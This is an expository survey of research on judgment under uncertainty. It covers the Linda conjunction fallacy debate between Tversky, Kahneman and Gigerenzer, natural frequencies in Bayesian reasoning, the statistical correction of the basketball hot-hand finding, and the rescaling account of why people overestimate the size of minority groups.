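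Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated some of these objections. They used a rating scale because people can sensibly rate two statements even when one includes the other, and so have no reason to read "but not a feminist" into the shorter one. The error rate hardly changed, but it fell from 82% to 57% when the bank teller statement included the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". This may mean that the new wording corrected some people's reading. Tversky and Kahneman thought that even a mention of feminism made the statement fit Linda better. When separate groups rated the two wordings, the longer one got a higher average (3.9 against 3.3), although both describe the same women.

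Problems that avoid the disputed words provide better evidence. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times. Participants chose a sequence and could win $25 if it appeared somewhere in the rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence cannot appear unless the shorter one does, and from any given starting point it is only two-thirds as likely. But the extra green makes it seem more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it.

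They also tested how people read one of the questions. In 1980, 93 people ranked what might happen if the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final, and 72% thought he was more likely to "lose the first set but win the match" than to "lose the first set". Another 56 students marked which of the outcomes matched various sequences of won and lost sets. Nearly all of them read "but" as requiring both things to happen, and took "lose the first set" to include matches that Borg lost. Misreadings may explain some of the answers about Linda, but not those about the die or the tennis match.

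Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors in the literature do not violate probability theory. Frequentist statisticians define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases. Linda is one woman who either is or isn't a bank teller, so on this definition no probability applies to her, and no answer about her can be wrong. Questions about how many women in a group are bank tellers, however, do have a correct answer.

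### Natural frequencies

Tversky and Kahneman had already found that people make this error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. They asked 147 students to estimate the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When the questions asked how many of 100 surveyed men fell into each group, 25% of 117 students made the error. The rate fell to 11% among 360 students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. In 1988 the psychologist Klaus Fiedler found a similar improvement when people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers.

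In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage extended the idea to Bayes' rule. One of their problems concerns a 40-year-old woman with a positive mammogram from routine screening. The probability of breast cancer at her age is 1%. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive result, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. To find the probability that the 40-year-old has cancer, a doctor must multiply 0.01 by 0.80 to get 0.008 and 0.99 by 0.096 to get 0.095, then divide 0.008 by the sum of the two, which gives 7.8%. In an earlier study, 95 of 100 physicians put the probability between 70% and 80%.

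The same information is easier to use when it is given as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of these have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also have a positive mammogram. So 103 women have a positive result, and 8 of them have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

Counts of this kind are now called natural frequencies. Calculating with them takes fewer steps and involves only whole numbers. There is also no need to use the base rate separately, because the 8 already reflects how few women have cancer. This works only if the counts come from an ordinary sample of the population. If researchers tested 1,000 women with cancer and 1,000 without, they would find 800 and 96 positive results, and dividing 800 by 896 would wrongly give a probability of 89%.

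Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 such problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg. They counted a solution as following Bayes' rule only if the number was right and the written working showed a valid method. Students succeeded on 16% of the problems stated as probabilities and 46% of those stated as counts. In a shorter version, which omitted the base rate and gave only the two figures needed for the final division, they succeeded on 28% and 50% respectively. A second experiment, with 15 students, compared probabilities for a single person ("if a woman has cancer, the probability is 80%") with percentages of a group ("80% of women with cancer") and found that the percentages did not help. Counts therefore seem to help because they simplify the calculation, not because they refer to a group of people.

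Natural frequencies also helped doctors. In a later study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), 46% of physicians' answers followed Bayes' rule when the problems used this format. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) showed that the format also helps with more complicated problems. This is the most useful practical result of the dispute, although about half of the answers in these studies were still wrong.

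Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explained the result by evolution. For most of human history, people learned about their surroundings by meeting cases one at a time, and percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. A mind adapted to counts might reason well with them and badly with percentages. But counts also make the calculation easier, which would help any mind, so the improvement does not require an evolutionary explanation.

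### The exchange of 1996

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that Gigerenzer had refuted a position they did not hold. They had never claimed that the wording of a problem made no difference, and they had themselves published the effect of counts on the conjunction fallacy. They proposed that counts help by making it easy to see that one group lies inside another. If so, counts should help only people who can compare the two groups.

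To test this, they asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda. One group of 36 estimated how many were high school teachers, bank tellers, and "bank tellers and active feminists". Of these students, 64% gave at least as many bank tellers as feminist bank tellers. Two other groups each estimated the teachers and only one of the bank teller categories. The median answer was "13–20" among the 33 students who estimated the bank tellers, and "more than 50" among the 31 who estimated the feminist bank tellers. Asking for counts had not removed the error, though no student in these two groups contradicted themselves.

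Kahneman and Tversky gave other examples of biased judgments of frequency. One group of students estimated that four pages of a novel contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing". Another group estimated that they contain fewer than 5 seven-letter words with "n" as the second-to-last letter, although these include every seven-letter word ending in "ing". In an experiment by the psychologists Gluck and Bower, people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients one by one and learned each time whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. When asked afterwards how often patients with a particular symptom had each disease, people answered as if the two diseases were equally common. This result counts against the claim that people reason well from cases they have met.

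Asking for frequencies can also replace one error with another. In a study of their knowledge of psychology, students answered 72% of the questions correctly. Their confidence in individual answers averaged 81%, which was too high, but their estimates of the share they had answered correctly averaged 63%, which was too low.

Kahneman and Tversky thought the frequentist objection irrelevant to the Linda problem, because the conjunction rule requires no numbers. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, she is a bank teller, so the shorter statement is true whenever the longer one is. They added that most people would agree that a particular person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Gigerenzer answered that if the person is already close to death, a sensible person might say "within a week", taking "within a year" to mean the rest of the year. This reply defends the answer by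 changing what the question means, and gives no reason to think that the rule fails for single events when both sides read the question the same way. The students who bet on the longer sequence of dice rolls could only lower their chance of winning by ignoring the rule.

Gigerenzer had a stronger case against the explanations. He wrote that the heuristics "explain too little and too much": too little because nobody had specified when people use each one, and too much because a researcher could fit one of them to almost any result afterwards. If people neglect base rates, a researcher can cite representativeness, and if they rely on base rates too heavily, anchoring on the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky replied that representativeness does not need to be defined in advance because researchers can measure it by asking people to rank resemblance, as they had done for Tom W. and Linda. That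 answers the charge for Linda, because the measured resemblance did predict the judgments, but it does not predict when a person will set resemblance aside and count.

Gigerenzer also denied claiming that all judgments of frequency are accurate. He and his colleagues had proposed models of when they would and would not be accurate. By his account, asking for counts reduced the error rate in the Linda problem from about 85% to 20% or less, a larger effect than any other remedy had achieved. He did not accept the separate-groups experiment as evidence of a fallacy, because a fallacy requires one person to hold inconsistent beliefs.

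### An experiment designed by both sides

Tversky died in June 1996. Kahneman continued the dispute with Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist who had worked with Gigerenzer. In an unpublished 1997 study, Hertwig had repeated the separate-groups experiment at the University of Munich with 30 students in each group. On average, the students estimated that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". The error disappeared with the last wording, which could not be read as "bank tellers or active feminists". Nearly a third of the students who saw "and" asked what it meant.

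Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to test the point together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, a method they called adversarial collaboration (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). Kahneman thought "who are" might push people towards the correct reading, so Hertwig proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is clumsy but cannot include people who are only one of the two. Hertwig predicted that this wording would eliminate the error, and Kahneman predicted that the error would persist. After one joint experiment, each side could design one more.

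Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to one key category. Participants did the same for James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, who was likely to be an artist and unlikely to be a Republican. In the first experiment, participants also estimated how many belonged to one unrelated category, such as high school teachers. Hertwig's experiment left out the unrelated category, while Kahneman's included five and asked participants to rank all the categories first. The table gives the average estimates.

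| Profile and experiment | Less likely category | More likely category | Both, with "and" | Both, with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda, joint | 24.6 | 58.1 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Linda, Hertwig's | 21.4 | 47.7 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Linda, Kahneman's | 14.3 | 47.9 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| James, joint | 28.9 | 41.0 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| James, Hertwig's | 19.8 | 45.1 | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| James, Kahneman's | 12.7 | 47.1 | 22.9 | 21.4 |

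The error occurs when the estimate for people who fit both categories is significantly higher than the estimate for the less likely category. For Linda, it appeared with "and" in all three experiments, and with "and are" in the joint experiment and Kahneman's but not in Hertwig's. For James, it did not appear with either wording in the joint experiment, and the other two experiments showed the same pattern as for Linda.

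Neither had predicted that the unrelated categories would matter, but both concluded that these categories led people to compare, and that comparison encourages the error. In the joint experiment, about two-thirds of participants gave answers that added up to 100, though nobody had asked them to, which suggests they were dividing the 100 people between the two categories they saw. In Munich, only a third had done so.

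Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about how the comparison affects people's answers. Kahneman thought people comparing categories pictured a typical member of each, while people who saw only one category read its wording more carefully. He admitted that he came up with this explanation after seeing the results. Hertwig pointed out that the extra categories had lowered the estimates for bank tellers, from 21.4 to 14.3, but barely changed those for "and are". On this view, an experimenter can make the error appear or disappear by choosing the other categories. The three experiments also used different groups of students, from Ohio State and Berkeley, so the categories may not be the only reason the results differed.

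Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people override representativeness under some conditions.

### The repeat with 1,032 people

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) registered their predictions and analysis in advance, then repeated the study with 1,032 people recruited online. Like Hertwig, they left out the unrelated categories, and they put each person into one of four groups.

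For Linda, the average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists". Both combined categories were about half a standard deviation above bank tellers alone (d of 0.49 and 0.50). The data were about 13 times as likely if the wording made no difference as if "and" raised the estimates, which is strong evidence against the ambiguity of "and" as the cause of the error. The results also fail to support Kahneman's explanation of Hertwig's experiment, because people who saw a single category made the error with "and are" this time. Hertwig's result may have come from chance or something particular to those students.

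For James there was no error. The average was 18.4 for Republicans, 15.2 for "Republicans and artists" and 15.6 for "Republicans and are artists".

Chandrashekar and colleagues suspect that James's description fits an artist less strongly than Linda's fits a feminist. Participants thought that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but that only 36 of 100 people like James were artists. Earlier researchers had found the error most often when one part of the statement seems likely and the other unlikely. The results for James fit this pattern, since the gap between the estimates for artists and Republicans was 12 and 18 points in the two experiments that found no error, and 25 and 34 points in the two that found one. Four results are too few to prove this, but they suggest that the fallacy depends on a description that strongly fits one half of the statement.

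Another result is harder to explain by resemblance. Participants also estimated, without a description, what percentage of all Americans belonged to their category. The averages were 8.6% for bank tellers and 11.0% for bank tellers and feminists. They did not make this error when estimating for women only. Some of these answers were careless, since the same people thought that 21% of women and 10% of men were bank tellers, which cannot give 8.6% overall.

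### What the dispute settled

Both sides now have to accept that misreading "and" does not fully explain the error about Linda, and that most people avoid the error when they estimate how many people are in each group, side by side. It is still unclear whether counts help because they suit an evolved habit of mind or because they show that one group lies inside the other. It is also unclear how far the error depends on the description, since researchers have tested Linda far more than any other character. Others have argued that the error comes from random noise in people's estimates rather than from a heuristic.

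Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had built their problems to produce the error. But they argued that the separate-groups design is closer to ordinary judgment, because a doctor, a juror or a newspaper reader usually considers one account at a time and seldom compares it with a simpler version. A person who hears only that a government staged an attack to start a war has nothing to remind them that adding the motive makes the claim less probable. Later researchers have looked for a link between conjunction errors and conspiracy beliefs.

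## Streaks in basketball: a popular belief called an illusion, 1985–2026

Basketball fans, players and coaches have long believed in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. Unlike judgments about Linda, this belief existed before psychologists studied it. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky concluded that the belief was an illusion and traced it to representativeness. For thirty years the hot hand was a standard example of a mental shortcut producing a popular false belief, and then two economists found a mistake in the paper's statistics.

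### What fans believed and what the records showed

Gilovich and colleagues asked 100 fans from Cornell and Stanford about an imaginary player who makes half of his shots. On average, the fans expected him to make 61% of his shots right after making one and 42% right after missing one. They expected a smaller difference for free throws, the unguarded shots a player gets after a foul, usually in pairs. For a player who makes 70% of his free throws, they expected him to make 74% of his second throws after making the first and 66% after missing it.

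Gilovich and colleagues did not find this pattern among professionals. In 48 home games of the 1980–81 season, nine Philadelphia 76ers players shot worse after several hits in a row. Nine Boston Celtics players, over two seasons, were no more likely to make a second free throw after making the first.

Games are a poor test of streak shooting, because opponents guard players more closely when they are scoring, and those players may try harder shots. The main evidence was therefore an experiment with 26 members of Cornell's men's and women's teams. Most took 100 shots, with money at stake, from a distance at which they usually made about half. They made 49% of the shots that followed three or more hits in a row and 45% of those that followed three or more misses, a difference that chance could easily produce. The shooter and an observer bet a few cents on the result of each shot beforehand,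 and Gilovich and colleagues concluded that neither could predict it. They called the belief a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

Gilovich and colleagues explained the belief in streaks by the law of small numbers, the expectation that even a short random sequence will look typical of chance. Chance produces more runs than people expect. Twenty tosses of a fair coin have a 77% chance of containing at least four identical results in a row. A fan who thinks such runs are too orderly for chance will decide that the player is hot. The researchers also found that people saw streak shooting in completely random sequences. They argued that if fans watch basketball this way, watching more games will not correct their belief.

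The same expectation is supposed to cause the gambler's fallacy, in which people think a run is about to end. It can lead to both errors if gamblers are sure that a roulette wheel never changes, while fans think that a player's form does. The economists Rabin and Vayanos worked out the conditions for this in 2010. But a researcher who does not know what people believe about the process cannot predict which error they will make. This supports Gigerenzer's complaint that heuristics can fit almost any result.

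### Three tosses of a coin

Gilovich and colleagues assumed that a player without a hot hand would do equally well after hits and after misses. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), Miller and Sanjurjo proved that, on average, such a player will appear to do worse after hits. Their simplest example is three tosses of a fair coin, which have eight equally likely sequences. For each sequence, someone writes down every toss that comes right after a head, then calculates the share of heads among those tosses.

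| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In two of the sequences, no toss follows a head, so there is no share to calculate. The shares for the other six add up to 2.5, and their average is 5/12, or about 42%.

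The coin is still fair, and four of the eight tosses that follow a head in the six sequences are heads. The average of the shares is lower because it gives each sequence the same weight. HHH contributes two heads but counts no more than HTT, which contributes a single tail. When a head follows a head, the next toss, if there is one, is also recorded, so heads tend to fall in sequences with more recorded tosses, where each toss counts for less.

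For streaks of one, there is an exact formula, which *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic* (2024) confirms by a different route. If p is the chance of success and n is the number of tries, then:

expected share after a success = p / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹) − (1 − p) / (n − 1)

With three tosses of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after a head is 2/3 − 1/4, or 5/12. With a hundred tosses it is 49.5%, so the bias almost disappears. The bias is much larger for longer streaks, because few tosses follow them. In a hundred tosses, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is 35%.

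Gilovich and colleagues had calculated each player's shooting percentages after hits and after misses, then averaged them across players. This has the same flaw as averaging across sequences of coin tosses. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that a player who takes 100 shots and always has a 50% chance of making the next one will, on average, have a success rate 8 percentage points lower after three hits in a row than after three misses in a row.

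### The 1985 result corrected

Miller and Sanjurjo calculated this bias for each Cornell player and removed it. One man made 57% of his shots both after three hits and after three misses, which looks perfectly consistent. Given his overall record, chance alone would have made his percentage about 9 points lower after three hits than after three misses, so his corrected difference is +9 points.

One of the 26 players never made three shots in a row. For the other 25, the correction raised the average difference from 3 percentage points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. Nineteen of the 25 now did better after hits, and for five of them the difference was statistically significant. As a check, Miller and Sanjurjo compared each player's real sequence with every possible ordering of the same hits and misses. This method avoids the bias, and its results agreed. For comparison, the best three-point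 shooter in the 2015–16 season of the National Basketball Association (NBA) beat the median one by 12 percentage points.

They also corrected or analysed four other sets of shots that players took without opponents. The table gives the difference between players' success rates after three hits and after three misses.

| Shooters | Players | Shots per player | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
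| Olympic players | not given | 40 | +18 points |
| Cornell players, 1985 | 25 | about 100 | +13 points |
| NBA three-point contest | 33 | at least 100 | +8 points |
| Former college players, 1979 | 6 | 540 | +7 points |
| Semi-professionals in Spain | 8 | 900 or more | +4 points |

All five estimates are positive, but they get smaller as the number of shots per player grows. The players and conditions also differed, so the number of shots may not be the reason. Still, the 13 percentage points from Cornell is probably too high for a typical player.

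### Replies to the correction

Gilovich replied that the samples had been large enough for the original conclusions to stand. The 2017 post *gilovich doubles hot hand denial*, on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls this a mathematical error. Each player took about 100 shots, but at most 30 of them followed three hits in a row, and for many players fewer than ten did.

The post adds that a few hits are only a weak sign that a player is hot, so comparing his shooting after hits with his shooting after misses underestimates the effect. Suppose a player makes 60% of his shots when he is hot and 45% otherwise, is hot a third of the time, and stays in the same state for several shots. The chance that he is hot is 54% after three hits and 16% after three misses. His success rate is then about 53% after the hits and 47% after the misses, a gap of 6 points, although the true gap between his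 two states is 15 points.

Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, were less convinced by the corrected result because they found that one man, Shooter 109, accounted for most of the statistical evidence from Cornell. He missed his first nine shots, soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, and then made 16 in a row. Chance would almost never produce this, even among 26 players. But after they allowed for the number of players tested, he was the only one whose shots consistently differed from chance. Of their eight tests on the whole group, four were significant with him included and only one without him.

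Miller and Sanjurjo's corrected figures for the other 24 players still average about 11 percentage points, but the experiment is too small to show whether that effect is real.

If half of all players shot 3.8 percentage points better than usual after three hits and 3.8 points worse after three misses, Ritzwoller and Romano's formulas imply that researchers would need about 17,000 shots for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This is a generous assumption, because the range is as wide as the gap between professionals at the 25th and 75th percentiles for shooting accuracy. The Cornell players took about 2,500 shots. Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that the experiments cannot show whether streaks are large or small.

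### Streaks in real games

Fans' beliefs are mostly about games, where there is far more data but less control over conditions. Lantis and Nesson (2019), in *Hot Shots*, analysed about 516,000 free throws and 2 million other shots from twelve NBA seasons. A player who had made his previous free throw was about 2 percentage points more likely to make the next, and one who had made four in a row was 4.5 percentage points more likely.

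They found no such effect in open play. Making one shot did not change the chance of making the next, once they allowed for the difficulty of both shots. After three made shots in a row, the chance fell by 0.6 percentage points. They controlled for distance, angle, timing, the players' ability and, in two seasons, how close the nearest defender was.

The NBA's three-point contest suggests why the two results differ. Contestants take five shots from each of five spots around the basket. Lantis and Nesson (2021), in *The Hot Hand in the NBA 3-Point Contest*, found that making a shot raised the chance of making the next one from the same spot by 4.9 to 9.5 percentage points. When players moved to a new spot, their earlier shots made no difference, even if they had just made three in a row. Streaks may therefore depend on repeating almost exactly the same movement, which players seldom do in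 a game. Miller and Sanjurjo had analysed the same contests and found that a streak raised the chance of making a shot from a new spot by nearly 9 percentage points. Lantis and Nesson note that this estimate drops to about 5 without the first three shots of each round, when no player could yet have made three in a row.

Other studies of games disagree. *Capability and opportunity in hot shooting performance* describes a 2014 study by Bocskocsky and colleagues, who used the NBA's tracking cameras to control for shot difficulty and found a small but significant hot hand. McNair, Margolin and colleagues (2020), in *The Hot Hand and Its Effect on the NBA*, found none in play and only weak evidence in free throws. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, found that some players have streaks beyond chance, while the average player does worse than expected after several hits.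 An average close to zero can therefore hide real streaks in a few players.

In *From streaks to synergies*, Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked for momentum in whole teams. They found that teams won 54.5% of the games that followed a win, and took this as a sign that winning makes further wins more likely. But good teams tend to win both before and after any given game. If teams' win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the figure would be 54.5% without any momentum. Their other test is better because it compares each team's results with the same results in random order. Streaks of six wins were about 15% more common than in the shuffled results, though a run of weak opponents could also cause this.

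### Do fans still overrate streaks?

Free throws allow the closest comparison between belief and fact. The fans in 1985 expected players to make a second throw 8 percentage points more often after a hit than after a miss, and later studies have found a difference of 2 or 3 points. For ordinary shots, the fans expected a difference of 19 points, and the largest study of games found about zero. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), an earlier post on Gelman's blog, lists two findings from the 1985 paper that survive: fans exaggerate the effect, and people see streaks in random sequences.

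Ritzwoller and Romano think the survey is weak evidence, because the fans answered questions about an imaginary player and the wording may have suggested that streaks exist. They propose asking observers to state the probability of a hit before each real shot, and paying them for accuracy.

Miller and Sanjurjo think players know more about streaks than Gilovich and colleagues allowed. The 1985 paper had tested each Cornell bettor separately, which made any skill hard to detect. When Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets, players' shooting percentage was about 7 points higher on shots that bettors had expected them to make than on other shots. In their Spanish experiment, semi-professionals also ranked their teammates by how much each improved after three hits, without watching the shots. The rankings matched the results fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.6. This is good evidence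 that players can tell which teammates are streaky, but rankings do not show whether they know how streaky each teammate is.

In games, professionals do seem to expect too much from a player who has just scored. Lantis and Nesson found that such a player is more likely to take his team's next shot, and takes it sooner and from further away. Defenders also guard him more closely. The team's expected score on that next shot falls by 0.017 points, so this response slightly hurts the team.

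### Who misjudged what

Fans were right that some players have streaks, at least when repeating the same shot, but probably wrong about how large streaks are in games. The researchers also made two mistakes. First, they expected the share of hits after a streak to be the same in a short random sequence as in a very long one, which is close to the error they attributed to fans. Second, they took the lack of a significant difference in a small experiment as evidence that there was no difference, although Tversky and Kahneman had warned psychologists in 1971 about relying on small samples.

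Miller and Sanjurjo report that nearly all the researchers and students they asked also made the first mistake. They describe a lottery ticket based on four tosses of a fair coin. It pays $10 if more than half of the tosses that come right after a head are also heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are, or if no toss follows a head, the coin is tossed four more times. The ticket is worth $4, though it seems to be worth $5.

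The same arithmetic may help explain the gambler's fallacy. Someone who watches many short sequences of coin flips and gives each sequence the same weight will find that, on average, heads follow heads less than half the time. Miller and Sanjurjo suggest that people could learn to expect reversals this way, by combining accurate observations wrongly.

The gambler's fallacy is still an error, because everyone agrees on how a fair coin behaves, and the paid coin-flip experiments by Benjamin and colleagues confirm that people misjudge it. There was no such agreement about basketball players, so Gilovich and colleagues had to estimate the true size of streaks before they could call the fans wrong, and their estimate was biased towards finding none.

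## Estimates of the size of minority groups, 2001–2026

Guesses about the size of many social groups can be checked against census counts. In January 2022 the polling company YouGov asked Americans, in two surveys of 1,000 adults each, to guess what percentage of the adult population belongs to each of 43 groups. The average guess was 41% for Black Americans (the true figure was 12%), 27% for Muslims (about 1%) and 21% for transgender people (about 0.6%). Respondents underestimated large groups, such as Christians (58%, against 70%) and people who finished high school (65%, against 89%). Their guesses were most accurate for groups close to half the population, such as married people (55%, against 51%).

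At first, most researchers treated such guesses as false beliefs about who lives in the country and looked for what had made each group seem so large.

### Fear, contact and the news

One early explanation was fear. In 1993 the political scientists Nadeau, Niemi and Levin reported that people who felt more threatened by minorities gave higher estimates of their numbers. In a newer version, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered*, Ponce de Leon, Rifkin and Larrick found that people may think a group that seems to threaten their values dominates a place even when it is a minority there.

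People overestimate the size of their own group, which fear does not explain. In 2001 Sigelman and Niemi found that Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to overestimate the Black share of the population. In the 2022 survey, Black respondents put it at 52% on average and everyone else at about 39%. First-generation immigrants thought that 40% of adults were first-generation immigrants, while non-immigrants said 31%. The true figure was 14%.

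Two other explanations, personal contact and news coverage, are versions of availability, like the explanations of how people judge causes of death. Someone who has many Black friends, or often sees Black people on television, may infer that the group is large. Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, asked 866 Americans to estimate the share of people of colour in their neighbourhood, city, state and country. White people who had people of colour among their family, friends and acquaintances overestimated the share in their neighbourhood and city more often than other white people. For the whole country, this difference almost vanished, and the white people who overestimated most often were those who reported seeing a lot of news about people of colour.

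This fits the idea that people rely on acquaintances to judge nearby places and on the news to judge the country. But the evidence is correlational and statistically weak. Eminente and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times and compared the resulting sets of percentages. On their scale, a difference can count as strong even when it is smaller than its standard error.

The three explanations also do not easily account for overestimates of the size of groups that nobody fears and the news rarely covers. YouGov's respondents guessed that 34% of adults are left-handed, when the true figure is 10% to 12%.

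### Rescaling

Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, proposed that most of the error in people's estimates does not depend on which group they are estimating. They pointed out that people also overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones in laboratory tasks, such as judging what share of the dots on a screen are white.

They argue that this is a sensible way to handle uncertainty. Suppose someone finds three trees of an unfamiliar species, all exceptionally tall. The best guess is that the species is tall, but not as tall as those three, because trees of that height are rare and these may be unusual. In the same way, a person who has rarely met a Cambodian American may suspect that their experience is unrepresentative and guess a higher figure than it suggests. The true share is about 0.07%, so the guess will be too high. Landy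 and colleagues use the term rescaling for this shift of an uncertain estimate toward a prior expectation.

Their formula works with log-odds, the logarithm of a group's share divided by the share of everyone else, because people seem to judge proportions on something like that scale. It assumes that a person's information about the group is accurate:

log-odds of the guess = γ × log-odds of the true share + (1 − γ) × log-odds of the prior

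The prior is the size a person expects a typical group to be. The weight γ (gamma) measures how far they trust their information about this group. With a weight of 1, the guess equals the true share, and with a weight of 0 it equals the prior. If p is the true share and δ (delta) is the prior expressed as odds, the same formula gives the guess directly:

guess = δ¹⁻ᵞpᵞ / (δ¹⁻ᵞpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

If the prior is 50%, its log-odds are zero, so only the first term matters. A group that makes up 1% of the population has odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of −4.60. Multiplying by a weight of 0.4 gives −1.84, which corresponds to odds of 0.159 to 1, or a guess of about 14%. The same calculation gives a guess of about 86% for a group that makes up 99%. The formula in effect raises the true odds to a power below 1, which is also how Benjamin measured people's underreaction to evidence in the urn problems.

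The weight of 0.4 is only an illustration. A weight of 0.25 brings the formula within about three points of YouGov's averages for the six groups in the table.

| Group | True share | Formula, weight 0.4 | Formula, weight 0.25 | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 0.6% | 11% | 22% | 21% |
| Muslim | 1% | 14% | 24% | 27% |
| Left-handed | about 11% | 30% | 37% | 34% |
| Black | 12% | 31% | 38% | 41% |
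| Christian | 70% | 58% | 55% | 58% |
| Finished high school | 89% | 70% | 63% | 65% |

The formula is less accurate for gun owners, who are 32% of adults. With a weight of 0.25 it gives 45%, but the average guess was 54%.

Landy and colleagues tested the formula on two international surveys. In the first, the polling company Ipsos MORI asked 11,527 people in 14 countries about the size of groups in their own country. The average guesses had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 17 percentage points when compared with the true figures and 6 points when compared with the formula's predictions. The second survey asked 38,339 Europeans what share of their country's population was born abroad. The corresponding errors were 9 points and 5 points.

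People in all 14 countries overestimated the number of immigrants, in some cases eightfold. Yet most of these guesses were lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size. If the formula is right, researchers need to explain why the overestimates aren't even larger.

This test has a weakness, because Landy and colleagues fitted the curve to the same guesses they used to judge it. Most of the small groups in the Ipsos survey were ones that people might fear or resent, such as Muslims, immigrants and the unemployed. If fear or resentment led people to overestimate the size of all these groups, the curve would fit those overestimates too, and they would look like rescaling.

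### Groups without a political charge

Asking about groups that arouse no strong feelings avoids this problem. In *The psychophysics of society*, Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018) asked 400 Americans about the size of 24 groups, including people under 95 and people living east of the Mississippi. On average, participants overestimated the size of all 14 groups that made up less than half the population and underestimated all 10 that made up more. Allowing for rescaling cut the error by more than half. Participants who knew less about politics or were worse with numbers rescaled more, as expected if rescaling comes from uncertainty.

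In the largest study, *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. They found that rescaling explained much of the systematic error and did far better than explanations based on attitudes to particular groups. People made the same errors about the share of Americans who have a valid passport or own a washing machine.

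These findings make it hard to treat a high guess as a sign of prejudice. Someone who has no idea how many Muslims live in the United States might reasonably say 50%, which is a far greater overestimate than the average. Landy and colleagues note that people who feel threatened by minorities may give higher estimates because they are more hostile or because they are less certain, and the raw guess cannot show which. Prejudice may still play a part, but researchers have to look for it in the error that remains after they allow for rescaling.

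Brower and Landy (2018), in *Bias in the Self-Knowledge of Global Communities*, tried to measure the bias that rescaling does not explain. They added a term that multiplies how common a group seems before any rescaling. Across three years of Ipsos surveys, they found no sign that people saw Muslims or immigrants as more common than they are, and in 2015 people seemed to see immigrants as less common than they were. People did overestimate how many of their fellow citizens had access to a computer, perhaps because the survey was online and everyone who took it had access to one. Landy and Schille-Hudson developed this work further in a paper published in *Cognitive Science* in December 2025.

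It is also unclear whether people believe their guesses. The average can mislead because a few very high guesses raise it. In *Some notes on probability judgement*, the former mathematical psychologist Danielle Navarro (2025) notes that the median guess for transgender people in the 2022 survey was 12%, while the average was 21%. She adds that if half the respondents knew the exact answer and the rest picked a number at random, the average for such a small group would still be about 25%. Respondents also ranked the groups by size roughly correctly and knew, for instance, that vegetarians outnumber transgender people.

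How reasonable it is to rescale depends on the prior. Landy and colleagues defend a prior of 50% by arguing that every group has a counterpart made up of everyone else, so the average share must be one half. But surveys mostly ask about minorities, and a person who noticed this would start from a lower prior.

### Minority salience

A rival account is that part of the error arises in what people notice and remember, before anyone asks them for a number. Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues (2022), in *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups in perception and memory*, proposed that people from minority groups attract attention because they are uncommon, so others remember seeing more of them than there were. They reported 12 experiments with 942 participants and called the result an "illusion of diversity". The result resembles that of Tversky and Kahneman's experiment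 with lists of names, in which people thought the sex with the more famous names was the more numerous.

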